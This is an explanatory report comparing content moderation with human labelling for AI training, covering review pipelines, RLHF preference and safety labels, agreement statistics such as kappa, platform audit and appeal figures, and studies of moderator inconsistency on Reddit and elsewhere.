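# What content moderation shows about the limits of human feedback for training AI

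## How moderators and AI raters make decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform leaves up and which it removes or hides. Software does much of this, and harder cases go to moderators, people who judge posts against the platform's written rules, known as its policy. Companies that build AI chatbots pay raters to make a related kind of judgment. Raters read a model's answers and record which one is better, or whether an answer is harmful, and the companies train models on those records. Each recorded judgment about one item is called a label, whether a person or a machine made it.

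Platforms have paid people to judge content for much longer than AI developers have. Researchers, regulators and the workers have documented some of the problems, including mistaken removals and psychological harm. How much of this applies to AI training depends on how similar moderating content is to rating AI outputs.

### One post through moderation

Suppose someone uploads to Facebook a photo of friends at a party, with a caption that includes an ethnic slur. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes what usually happens next. Ofcom wrote it after two years of discussions with six companies, including the owners of Facebook and YouTube. The account is simplified, and individual services differ from it in places.

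Software first compares the upload with databases of known prohibited material and blocks any copy. The party photo matches nothing, so it appears on the site, typically within seconds. It may then be flagged by a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Another user may also report it, picking the relevant rule from a list. If the classifier's estimate is high enough, the software may remove the post without involving a person, which is common for spam. A slur among friends is less clear-cut, so the post joins a queue for human review. It may stay visible while it waits, perhaps lower down in people's feeds.

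Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts for review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. It wants reviewers to spend their time on severe, novel and complex cases and software to handle the obvious ones. Moderators therefore see unusually difficult posts, and their error rate on these is probably higher than it would be on ordinary posts.

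According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through an assigned queue. Posts that depend on context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can escalate them to specialists. Most reviewers work for Meta's partner companies, and in 2022 Meta put their number at over 15,000. Moderators apply a service's published rules and, on some services, Ofcom notes, a longer internal set with definitions, exceptions and examples that the public may never see. Meta's review tool also highlights slurs for the region in question and explains terms in pop-up notes. This guidance and knowledge matter for the party photo, because the same word can be an attack from one person and self-empowerment from another. The moderator then decides whether to remove the post. A removal can also bring a penalty for the account, such as a temporary ban on posting.

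Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) described weekly audits of a sample of decisions, and regular audits of the auditors. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in 2024, still describes regular sampling. It also acknowledges that two reviewers looking at the same post would "in theory" always decide alike, but that in practice their judgments vary where the policy is not specific enough.

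Meta uses a similar check to estimate precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules. Staff relabel a sample of the posts the company acted on. Meta's *Precision* says that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties, and that these labellers also make mistakes. Meta is therefore judging a moderator's decision against another human label, made with more care. This measure also leaves out posts that moderators wrongly left up. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

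Finally, the person who posted the photo can usually appeal. They may give a reason or add context, and a moderator then upholds the removal or restores the post. Some services also let the person who reported a post appeal a decision to keep it.

### One prompt through AI labelling

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "I've locked myself out of my flat. How do I pick the lock?" The developer has its model write two answers. Answer A explains the technique step by step, while Answer B gives a rough outline and recommends a locksmith.

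Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Developers also fall back on comparisons when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

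AI raters follow detailed instructions that the buyer and vendor agree on for each task. Outsiders normally never see these instructions, but in 2022 OpenAI released the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Getting such instructions right takes several attempts. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which the buyer throws away much of the first batches of data while the two sides work out what they want.

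The rater then records a preference label, usually on a graded scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint for early versions of its model Claude, so raters had to pick one answer even when they thought the two were equally good. Most developers then reduce the grades to a simple choice between the two answers, which removes the distinction between "slightly better" and "far better". Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* shows the resulting format: a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one.

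For a safety label, the rater instead judges a single request or answer against a description of what is unacceptable, and decides whether it is harmful and how harmful. This is close to what a moderator does.

Developers then combine the raters' judgments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook rather than a developer's own record, outlines a typical set-up in which three people judge each pair, at $2 to $5 per comparison, and the developer discards pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If one of the three raters prefers the locksmith answer, the developer discards the lock question. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar wider practice, in which developers train on the majority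 label and filter out or give less weight to items with high disagreement.

The surviving pairs are used to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* considers 68% to 75% accuracy good on comparisons held back for testing, and warns that a higher figure often means the reward model has learned quirks of the labelling. In the last stage, the chatbot writes many new answers, most of which no rater sees. The reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

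According to Lambert, that single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

Safety labels can help train a reward model too. They can also train a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers while the chatbot is in use and blocks some of them.

### Where human labels still enter training in 2026

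Developers now have other sources of feedback. Where a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests, software can grade the output. Software can also produce preference pairs. In one of Lambert's examples, the developer asks a model to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase, then asks again without that condition, and a short piece of code identifies which answer is all in lowercase.

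For tasks that software cannot check, developers can use AI feedback, in which a model does the rater's job, usually by following written principles or a rubric (a marking scheme). According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, AI feedback costs about a tenth as much as human labelling and agrees with human raters 85% to 90% of the time.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes dropping the conventional reward model altogether. It scores checkable tasks with rules and test cases. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, reasoning about each answer before scoring it. Training improves its judging and its writing together. The company still uses "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

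Other developers still say explicitly that they use human judgments. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, and Google (2026) listed it again in a July summary of Gemini's training data.

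Documents of this kind show that human labels are used, and roughly for what, but they are a poor guide to what share of the labels come from humans. Using fewer human labels also does not necessarily make a system less dependent on their quality. If a small set of them is used to tune an AI judge, a bias in that set could affect every score the judge gives.

### Error, disagreement and inconsistency

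People who discuss labelling tend to use these words loosely, which makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong. The party photo and the lock question help show how their meanings differ.

An error is a label that goes against the policy in a case the policy settles. Suppose the policy bans slurs but lets people use them about their own group, and the caption makes clear that the poster is doing so. A moderator who removes the photo has made an error. A rater also makes an error by preferring Answer B if the instructions put accuracy above everything else and B wrongly claims that picking your own lock is a crime everywhere.

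Disagreement means only that different people gave different labels to the same item. If nothing in the post shows whether the poster belongs to the group, one moderator may remove it and another may keep it, and the policy does not say which of them is right. If both answers about the lock are accurate, one rater may want full instructions while another thinks calling a locksmith is the sensible advice. Neither rater has made a mistake, and they may not even differ in their values. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Raters who interpret the word differently are answering different questions.

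Inconsistency means treating the same or equivalent items differently when there is no relevant difference between them. For example, a moderator keeps a photo on Monday and removes an identical one on Thursday. A platform leaves up one person's caption and takes down an equivalent caption from someone else. A rater prefers Answer A when it appears on the left, but prefers Answer B when the two change places. If the policy settles the case, at least one of the conflicting labels must be an error. Otherwise, the conflict is still a sign that the label may not reflect a stable view.

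Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where people often answer questions on which they hold no opinion. A rater who must choose between two nearly identical answers, with no option to call a tie, may also be answering without a preference. If raters have no preference, averaging their choices cannot reveal one. Repeating questions can expose this problem, but it cannot identify a rater who misreads "helpful" the same way every time.

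Rater errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors, such as those caused by lapses in attention, occur independently, so a majority vote among several raters removes much of their effect. Systematic errors occur when most raters share a bias, such as preferring longer answers whatever their content, and adding raters only reinforces it. Systematic errors are more dangerous for a reward model because training will push the chatbot towards whatever the bias favours.

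### Measuring agreement with kappa

Agreement between two people is easy to count and easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts. Both remove 50, both keep 850, and they split on the other 100. If the splits fall evenly, the counts are these:

| | Reviewer 2 removes | Reviewer 2 keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 removes** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Reviewer 1 keeps** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
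| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 900 posts, or 90%. But each of them keeps nine posts in ten, so they would agree most of the time even if they chose at random. The chance that both would keep a given post is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both would remove it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 82%.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts that amount and asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

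kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.44 is the less misleading figure here because, of the 150 posts that at least one reviewer wanted to remove, the reviewers agreed on removing only 50.

Preference labels have a different rate of chance agreement from moderation decisions. If the developer shuffles which answer appears first, each position should win about half the time, so raters would agree by chance about 50% of the time. On that assumption, the 85% to 90% agreement between AI judges and people in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 to 0.80. Comparing raw percentages would therefore be misleading, because 90% agreement between moderators is quite a different result from 90% agreement between raters.

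Kappa measures only how much raters agree. Two moderators who both overlooked the exception for people using slurs about their own group could agree on every such post and be wrong each time. A low kappa could result from carelessness, a vague policy or a real difference in values, and the score alone does not show which.

### What the two jobs share, and where they part

Moderators and AI raters both apply written rules, often unpublished, to more material than anyone could consider without rushing. Outside firms supply much of the labour for both. To check quality, platforms score moderators' decisions against an auditor's, and labelling projects commonly slip in items for which a senior person has already fixed the answer.

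Moderators and AI raters plausibly both make decisions quickly, though the evidence for this similarity is weaker. Ofcom describes backlogs and suggests that more staff might allow more careful review of difficult cases. Ghafouri and colleagues name time pressure as a cause of snap judgments among raters. Neither source measures how long decisions take.

Moderators and AI raters differ most in the question they answer. A moderator decides whether one post breaks a rule, while a rater doing a preference task decides which of two texts is better, and usually picks one even if both are bad. When an auditor overrules a moderator, both can check the decision against the policy, but an auditor who prefers the other of two poems has only added another preference. Error rates from moderation are therefore a reasonable starting point for thinking about safety labels, but a weak one for preference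 labels, which often have no settled answer.

Platforms and AI developers also handle hard cases differently. A platform has to decide whether to remove the party photo, since leaving it up is itself a decision, but a developer can drop the lock question from the dataset. Dropping it makes the data look cleaner but gives the reward model fewer examples of questions on which people disagree.

Platforms learn of some moderation mistakes because people notice that their photos have been removed and have a reason to complain. Nobody appeals against a training label, because the rater's choice between two answers wrongs no identifiable person, and a user who later gets a poor answer cannot trace it to a label. Lambert points out that commercial RLHF is also closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

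A moderator's decision mainly affects one post and one account, whereas a preference label helps set the scores for a very large number of later answers. One stray label will hardly matter among the 100,000 to 500,000 pairs that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests, but a habit that many raters share will noticeably affect those scores.

Even this contrast is a matter of degree, because moderators' decisions are also used as training data, just as AI raters' are. Ofcom explains that platforms train classifiers on examples that people have judged, and Meta says it uses every reviewer decision this way. A moderator who misjudges the party photo wrongs its owner and also gives the classifier a bad example, which may affect how it treats similar captions from other people.

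## Error rates in platform audits and appeals

The main public evidence on how often moderators are wrong comes from platforms' audits of past decisions and from users' appeals. Large platforms publish figures from both, partly because the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to report on their moderation.

### Meta's estimates of wrongful removals

Meta reported precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, which implies that roughly one in eleven removals on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram were mistakes. Meta first published this measure in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so Instagram appears to have improved while Facebook has hardly changed.

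Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the partisan news site The Post Millennial, gives Meta's counts of wrongful removals for the third quarter of 2025: more than 36.5 million on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. Meta also made the more flattering comparison that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 posts made that quarter. But Meta removed less than 1% of all posts, so the share wrongly removed would have been under 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

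According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company estimates mistaken removals by multiplying the number of removals in each category by the share that were wrong, then adding up the results. It does this because Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so spam dominates any overall average. For a hypothetical example, if 92% of 300 million spam removals were right but only 60% of 8 million violence removals were, overall precision would still be 91%, which would hide the 40% error rate for violence.

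Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a rise in wrongful removals in late 2025 to a bug, which increased their number by over 100% "during a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. Otherwise the rate of mistakes stayed about the same. The effect on the quarter's total depends on how long the bug lasted. Doubling the mistakes for one week, for example, would add about 8%.

### Human error in the audit

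Meta reports precision with a 95% range, but the range covers only the chance variation from relabelling a sample of removed posts. It does not cover mistakes by the relabellers, which Meta says typically do not affect the measurement.

Auditors' errors could substantially lower the measured precision of a platform's removals, meaning the share judged correct. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 sampled removals were correct, a true precision of 95%, and the auditors relabelling them make random errors on 5% of posts. They will wrongly mark 95 of the correct removals as mistakes and wrongly approve 5 of the incorrect ones. Measured precision is then 1,810 out of 2,000, or 90.5%, and about half of the apparent mistakes are the auditors' errors.

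Random errors in an audit tend to make good moderation look worse than it is. Adding a second labeller, with a third to break ties, greatly reduces this effect. If all three make independent errors at the same 5% rate, measured precision is about 94.3%, close to the true value. But the labellers may share a misreading of the policy with the moderators they are checking, perhaps because everyone had the same training. They will then approve the moderators' mistakes, and measured precision will be too high.

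There is some evidence that labellers' habits affect measurements in practice. Meta also uses labelled samples to estimate prevalence, or how common rule-breaking content is on its platforms. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how people labelled the samples. Precision is calculated from the same kind of labels, so it may be just as sensitive to such changes. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) also describes frequent disputes between moderators and auditors over the auditors' verdicts.

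### Violations that stay up

Precision doesn't count posts that stay up, so a platform could get a nearly perfect score by removing only the most blatant spam. Detecting this requires measuring recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform catches.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported under the DSA for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported precision of 96% but recall of only 52%. Out of about 185 rule-breaking posts, software with those scores would remove 96 and miss 89, which would stay up unless a person caught them. It would also remove four harmless posts. Instagram reported higher recall, at 73%.

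Some of the other figures are hard to take at face value. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding. Accuracy here means the share of all posts that the software classified correctly, and since nearly all posts are harmless, software that removed nothing would score almost as well. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that it probably defined recall differently for the two. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues list 91.8% for the second half. It seems more likely that TikTok counted differently than that its moderation got so much worse in six months.

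Platforms can also reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech, and Nightingale reports that Meta later said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta stopped looking proactively for all but the most serious violations. Facebook's removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, while violent content and harassment became more common. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, so better judgment explains at most part of the fall in mistakes.

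### Mistakes by people and mistakes by software

An error rate for human moderators alone would be the most useful number for AI labelling, but Meta's precision and its counts of wrongful removals combine reviewers' mistakes with those of software. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software removed 19.3 million (81%) of the 23.8 million posts that Facebook took down in the EU in the first half of 2025.

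With that split, an overall precision of 91% is very little evidence of how precise the human reviewers were. If the software was right 90% of the time, the reviewers must have been right 95% of the time. If the software was right 95% of the time, the reviewers were right only 74% of the time. The split is also uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

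The best-known estimate for human moderators is older and rougher. Barrett, writing for a research centre at New York University, estimated that Facebook moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. He multiplied three million reviews a day by an error rate of a tenth, basing both numbers on statements by Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. Zuckerberg (2017) referred in an open letter to Facebook reviewing over 100 million pieces of content a month, and Zuckerberg (2018) conceded in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that its reviewers got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong.

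The two inputs are poorly matched, because the volume is 21 months older than the error rate and Facebook was hiring reviewers quickly during that period. Both numbers are minimums. Barrett also describes the three million as items that users and software had reported for possible removal, and people may not have reviewed all of them. He does not explain how Facebook measured the error rate. The figure of 300,000 is therefore a rough estimate, but moderators were probably making hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day around 2018.

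Facebook made 36.5 million wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 a day. This does not confirm the estimate of 300,000 errors a day, because the count leaves out posts that moderators wrongly kept, and software probably made most of the removals. The one-in-ten error rate is more useful than that estimate because it is at least the company's own statement about human moderators.

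In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook called on the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions, according to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. The DSA requires indicators of accuracy for automated moderation but not for human decisions. Meta has mentioned a test in which new AI models were better than its human reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonators, but it did not give the reviewers' error rate.

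### Why an appeal rate is not an error rate

The share of appealed decisions that platforms reverse is much higher than the error rate in audits. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to appeal, so this does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

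Take 10,000 removals at 91% precision, so that 900 are wrong. Suppose users appeal half of the wrong removals and 5% of the right ones, and that whoever hears the appeals never makes a mistake:

| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong removals** | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| **Right removals** | 9,100 | 455 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 905 | 450 |

The platform reverses 450 of 905 appeals, or about 50%, although only 9% of its removals were wrong. If the people whose posts it wrongly removed are easily discouraged and only 10% of them appeal, the platform reverses 90 of 545 appeals, or 17%, even though its moderation is exactly as good as before.

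In general, if *w* is the share of removals that are wrong, and users appeal a share *a* of the wrong removals and *b* of the right ones, then:

reversal rate = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

Platforms can publish the reversal rate, but nobody can work out *w* from it without knowing how *a* and *b* compare.

Facebook's EU appeals data give only a loose estimate of how often its removals are wrong. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 2.25 million appeals against removals of ordinary posts and restored the post in 786,000 cases, or 35%. The restored posts equal about 3% of all removals in that period, so if every reversal was correct, at least roughly 3% of removals were wrong. This is approximate because some appeals concerned earlier removals. The data set no useful upper limit, because users did not appeal about 90% of removals and there is no way to tell from appeals how many of those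 were mistakes. Meta also cautions that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some errors never lead to a restoration.

Appeals are better for detecting a rise in wrongful removals than for measuring it. Davy reports that Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but the appeals could not show how many more.

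### Differences between policies and languages

Facebook relies on software far more for some rules than for others, so comparing policy areas gives an indirect look at human reviewers. These are Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2025:

| Policy area | Removals | Removed by software | Appeals that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
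| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Users won far fewer appeals over bullying and violence, where people made most of the removals, than over nudity, where software did. This might mean that people remove fewer posts by mistake, but there are other explanations. Users filed about 23 appeals for every 100 bullying removals, compared with 14 for nudity, so more of the bullying appeals may have been hopeless. Reviewers can also see fairly easily that a picture contains no nudity, but they may side with a colleague over whether a joke was bullying. Hateful conduct does not fit the pattern, because it had the fewest successful appeals even though software made half of the removals.

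Meta publishes the share of automated removals that it later restored, broken down by language. On Facebook this ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. A low figure could mean that the software works well in that language or that its speakers seldom appeal. Meta does not publish a matching breakdown for human reviewers.

### Independent review of disputed posts

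EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that from April 2025 to March 2026, staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the roughly 2,900 cases where they could see the content.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre found for the user by default. Including these cases would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they reflect platforms' cooperation rather than their judgment.

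Most of the cases the Centre could examine concerned hate speech. It disagreed with 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and with 45% of 77 decisions to remove posts for hate speech. For posts left up, the disagreement rate ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

These error rates don't apply to hate speech moderation in general, because the posts are far from a random sample. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, and many such groups submit posts in bulk to document a problem. The Centre sided with one of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, 84% of the time. People who know the local language and its slurs are well placed to find violations that a platform has missed.

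In the first half of 2025, EU users asked Facebook to reconsider 1.94 million decisions about posts they had reported, and Meta removed about 190,000 of the posts, or 10%. Appeals Centre Europe overturned Facebook in 55% of the cases it reviewed about posts left up. The Centre may receive stronger cases or read the policies differently. It may also review cases more carefully, since it takes 65 days on average, while Meta's median for complaints is under an hour. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and it knows of only a handful in the three organisations' cases that platforms have carried out. Some of the 59% is therefore unresolved disagreement rather than established error.

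### The missing audits of AI labels

AI training labels have no well-known equivalent of these figures. Developers do not appear to report regularly what share of their safety labels a more careful rater would reverse. Some may have released such a figure for a particular dataset, and many presumably track something similar in private, since labelling projects commonly include hidden test questions. There are also no appeals to count, because nobody is in a position to contest a training label.

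A developer could audit safety labels much as Meta audits removals. It would have other people relabel a sample of the prompts that raters had marked harmful, then report the precision. It could do the same with prompts marked harmless to find the harmful ones that raters had missed. This second check should be easier for a developer than for a platform, because harmful items are rare among ordinary posts but a developer can deliberately include many in a safety dataset. Preference labels often have no settled answer, so auditing them this way would mostly measure disagreement rather than error.

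Error rates from moderation are an imperfect substitute for such audits. Zuckerberg's one in ten is the closest match to safety labelling, since it describes people applying a written policy. But it dates from 2018 and comes from a queue where users or programs had already flagged many of the posts as suspicious. Raters could well do better than that on ordinary prompts and worse on borderline ones.

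## Inconsistent rule application in moderation records

A moderation team can be inconsistent as well as wrong, so whether a post is removed depends on who reviews it. Checking for this requires records of individual decisions, which large platforms seldom release in a usable form. Some subreddits, the communities that make up the discussion site Reddit, do publish them. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules and enforce them with the help of bots that automatically remove or approve comments.

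### Disputed comments on Reddit

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove 3.7 million comments in 24 subreddits over the five years up to November 2022. They call a comment disputed if one moderator removed it and another approved it. Bots count as moderators, so a comment is also disputed if a bot removed it and a person restored it.

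The study's headline claim is that one in seven moderation cases is disputed, but this is a share of moderation actions (578,251 of 4,272,178, or 13.5%), not of comments. Every disputed comment involves at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 comments are disputed, which is 8% of all comments, or about one in thirteen.

According to the study, 46% of disputed cases include a bot and 54% involve only people. In the same study, a bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and only 8% began and ended with a person, so these figures cannot all be shares of cases. The 46% and 54% are again counts of actions, and they make sense if they show who took each action. If every dispute consisted of two actions, the study's mix of sequences would give bots 48% of the actions and people 52%, close to the reported split. The 87% is probably the better guide to how often bots start a dispute.

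Most disputes, then, are people correcting software. In 93% of the sequences where a bot acted first and a person second, the bot removed a comment and the person immediately approved it. Some filters were very crude. One, meant to catch discussion of transgender topics, searched for the letters "tren" and removed a comment containing "entrenched".

Disputes that began and ended with a person affected at most about 23,000 comments, well under 1% of the total. This share doesn't measure how often moderators agree, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator reviews the comment and acts against the first, and usually nobody reviews it again.

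Moderators left a usable reason for only 594,000 comments. Among these, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to sway its discussions, were also more common among disputed cases. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, seldom caused disputes. Moderators can check length by counting characters, but whether a comment is trolling depends on what its writer intended. Since these figures include disputes with bots, mistakes by word filters may explain part of the pattern.

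Decisions on comments that divided human moderators seem harder for language models to predict. The researchers asked six models to predict the final decision from the comment and the subreddit's rules. The best overall, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 out of 1 on comments that people had handled without a dispute and 0.59 where a bot was involved in the dispute. Where people had disagreed with each other, it scored 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. Newer models might do better on all three groups.

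When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been in the role 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days, from 11,587 pairs). Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones. They may be right, but they treat the last action on each comment as the correct one, so they could not have found senior moderators overruling good decisions. The gap could also arise because junior moderators are less willing to reverse senior ones. It is also small for teams in which some people have served for years, and the researchers had joining dates for only about 60% of the human moderators.

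The 24 subreddits are not typical of Reddit. Their moderators chose to publish the logs, most of the subreddits cover political or controversial subjects (such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism), and the researchers selected communities with enough disputes to study. The logs omit private discussions between moderators, so some apparent disputes may be cases where a moderator asked a colleague for a second opinion and accepted it. Volunteers enforcing their own community's rules also differ from contractors applying a company's policy.

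### When several people judge the same posts

A better test of consistency is to have several people judge the same items independently. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) report knowing of only two studies that had done this with Reddit moderators. In both, the moderators disagreed with each other far more often than the logs suggest. Their judgments also differed from what had happened to the comments 28% of the time in one study and 26% in the other.

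Other studies come closer to commercial moderation, though few use paid moderators. In *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017) had five annotators judge 1,500 reader comments from a Greek sports site. In *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* (2023), four moderators at a news site picked out comments worth featuring, a choice that depends more on taste than on rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had annotators label posts for hate speech across several languages and countries.

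| Study | Who judged what | Raw agreement | Kappa or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study in Koshy and colleagues | Reddit moderators, 222 comments | 77% | 0.46 |
| Second study in Koshy and colleagues | Reddit moderators, 134 comments | 87% | not given |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Annotators, 1,500 comments | 81% | 0.47 |
| *Hybrid moderation in the newsroom* | News moderators, comments to feature | not given | 0.62 |
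| *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* | Annotators, hate speech | not given | 0.50 |

When people judged whether a comment was acceptable, kappa was close to 0.5, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Small differences between these numbers don't mean much, because kappa also depends on how common violations are. In the hate speech study, annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam for more than 97% of posts, but kappa was only 0.25, partly because scams were so rare.

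The image-sharing platform Pinterest compared its trained, outsourced reviewers, the group most like AI raters, with its policy specialists in two policy areas (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Using the majority decision of three reviewers instead of one reviewer's decision raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 3.4 points in one area and 2.7 in the other. Some mistakes must therefore have been made by only one of the three reviewers, because a majority vote cannot correct mistakes that most of them share. Pinterest keeps the underlying scores confidential, so how much error the reviewers share is unknown.

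### Four causes of inconsistency

Vague wording is the simplest cause of inconsistent decisions. Koshy and colleagues mention a moderator who was told on joining to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better". Two conscientious people could follow that instruction and reach opposite decisions on almost anything. Companies write tighter rules, but these still have gaps. Specialists at Pinterest examine the kinds of widely seen posts that keep turning up as violations in its daily samples, and they sometimes conclude that the policy is ambiguous and needs clarifying.

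Reviewers may also lack context or knowledge of the language. One Reddit bot removed a comment by someone who jokingly called himself a "europoor", because the word was on a list of racist terms. A person reading the whole sentence could see that he meant himself. Human reviewers have the same difficulty when they see too little of a conversation. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) cites research in which showing annotators the surrounding conversation improved the quality and consistency of hate speech labels. Local knowledge probably matters too and may partly explain why the Slovak association digiQ won most of its disputes with platforms.

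Missing context may be hard to fix by rewriting a rule. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers rated draft rules for qualities such as clarity and relevance. They tended to agree less when a rule depended on someone's intent, qualifications about risk, or claims that the content alone could not settle.

Rules also change. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) records that the subreddit r/antiwork had a rule reading "No politicians, no CEOs" on 27 June. By 4 July it read "No politicians, no employers, no landlords, no cops." Moderators might have approved a landlord's comment one week and removed an identical one the next. The two decisions would look inconsistent, even though both followed the rule in force at the time. There would be a real inconsistency if a moderator missed the change and kept applying the old rule.

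Rules can also change informally. The Greek sports site sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, such as during violent events. Pavlopoulos and colleagues later had annotators judge 1,500 of the site's comments again by the normal standard. The moderators had rejected 29% of these comments, while the annotators rejected 22%. Some of this gap may be due to different people judging the comments.

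There is less evidence that moderators have too many rules to remember. *CoPE* (2025) describes how rules accumulate. Companies want reviewers to use as little personal judgment as possible, so policy teams write black-and-white rules and try to cover a growing number of edge cases. The paper does not document how this growth affects moderators' ability to remember the rules.

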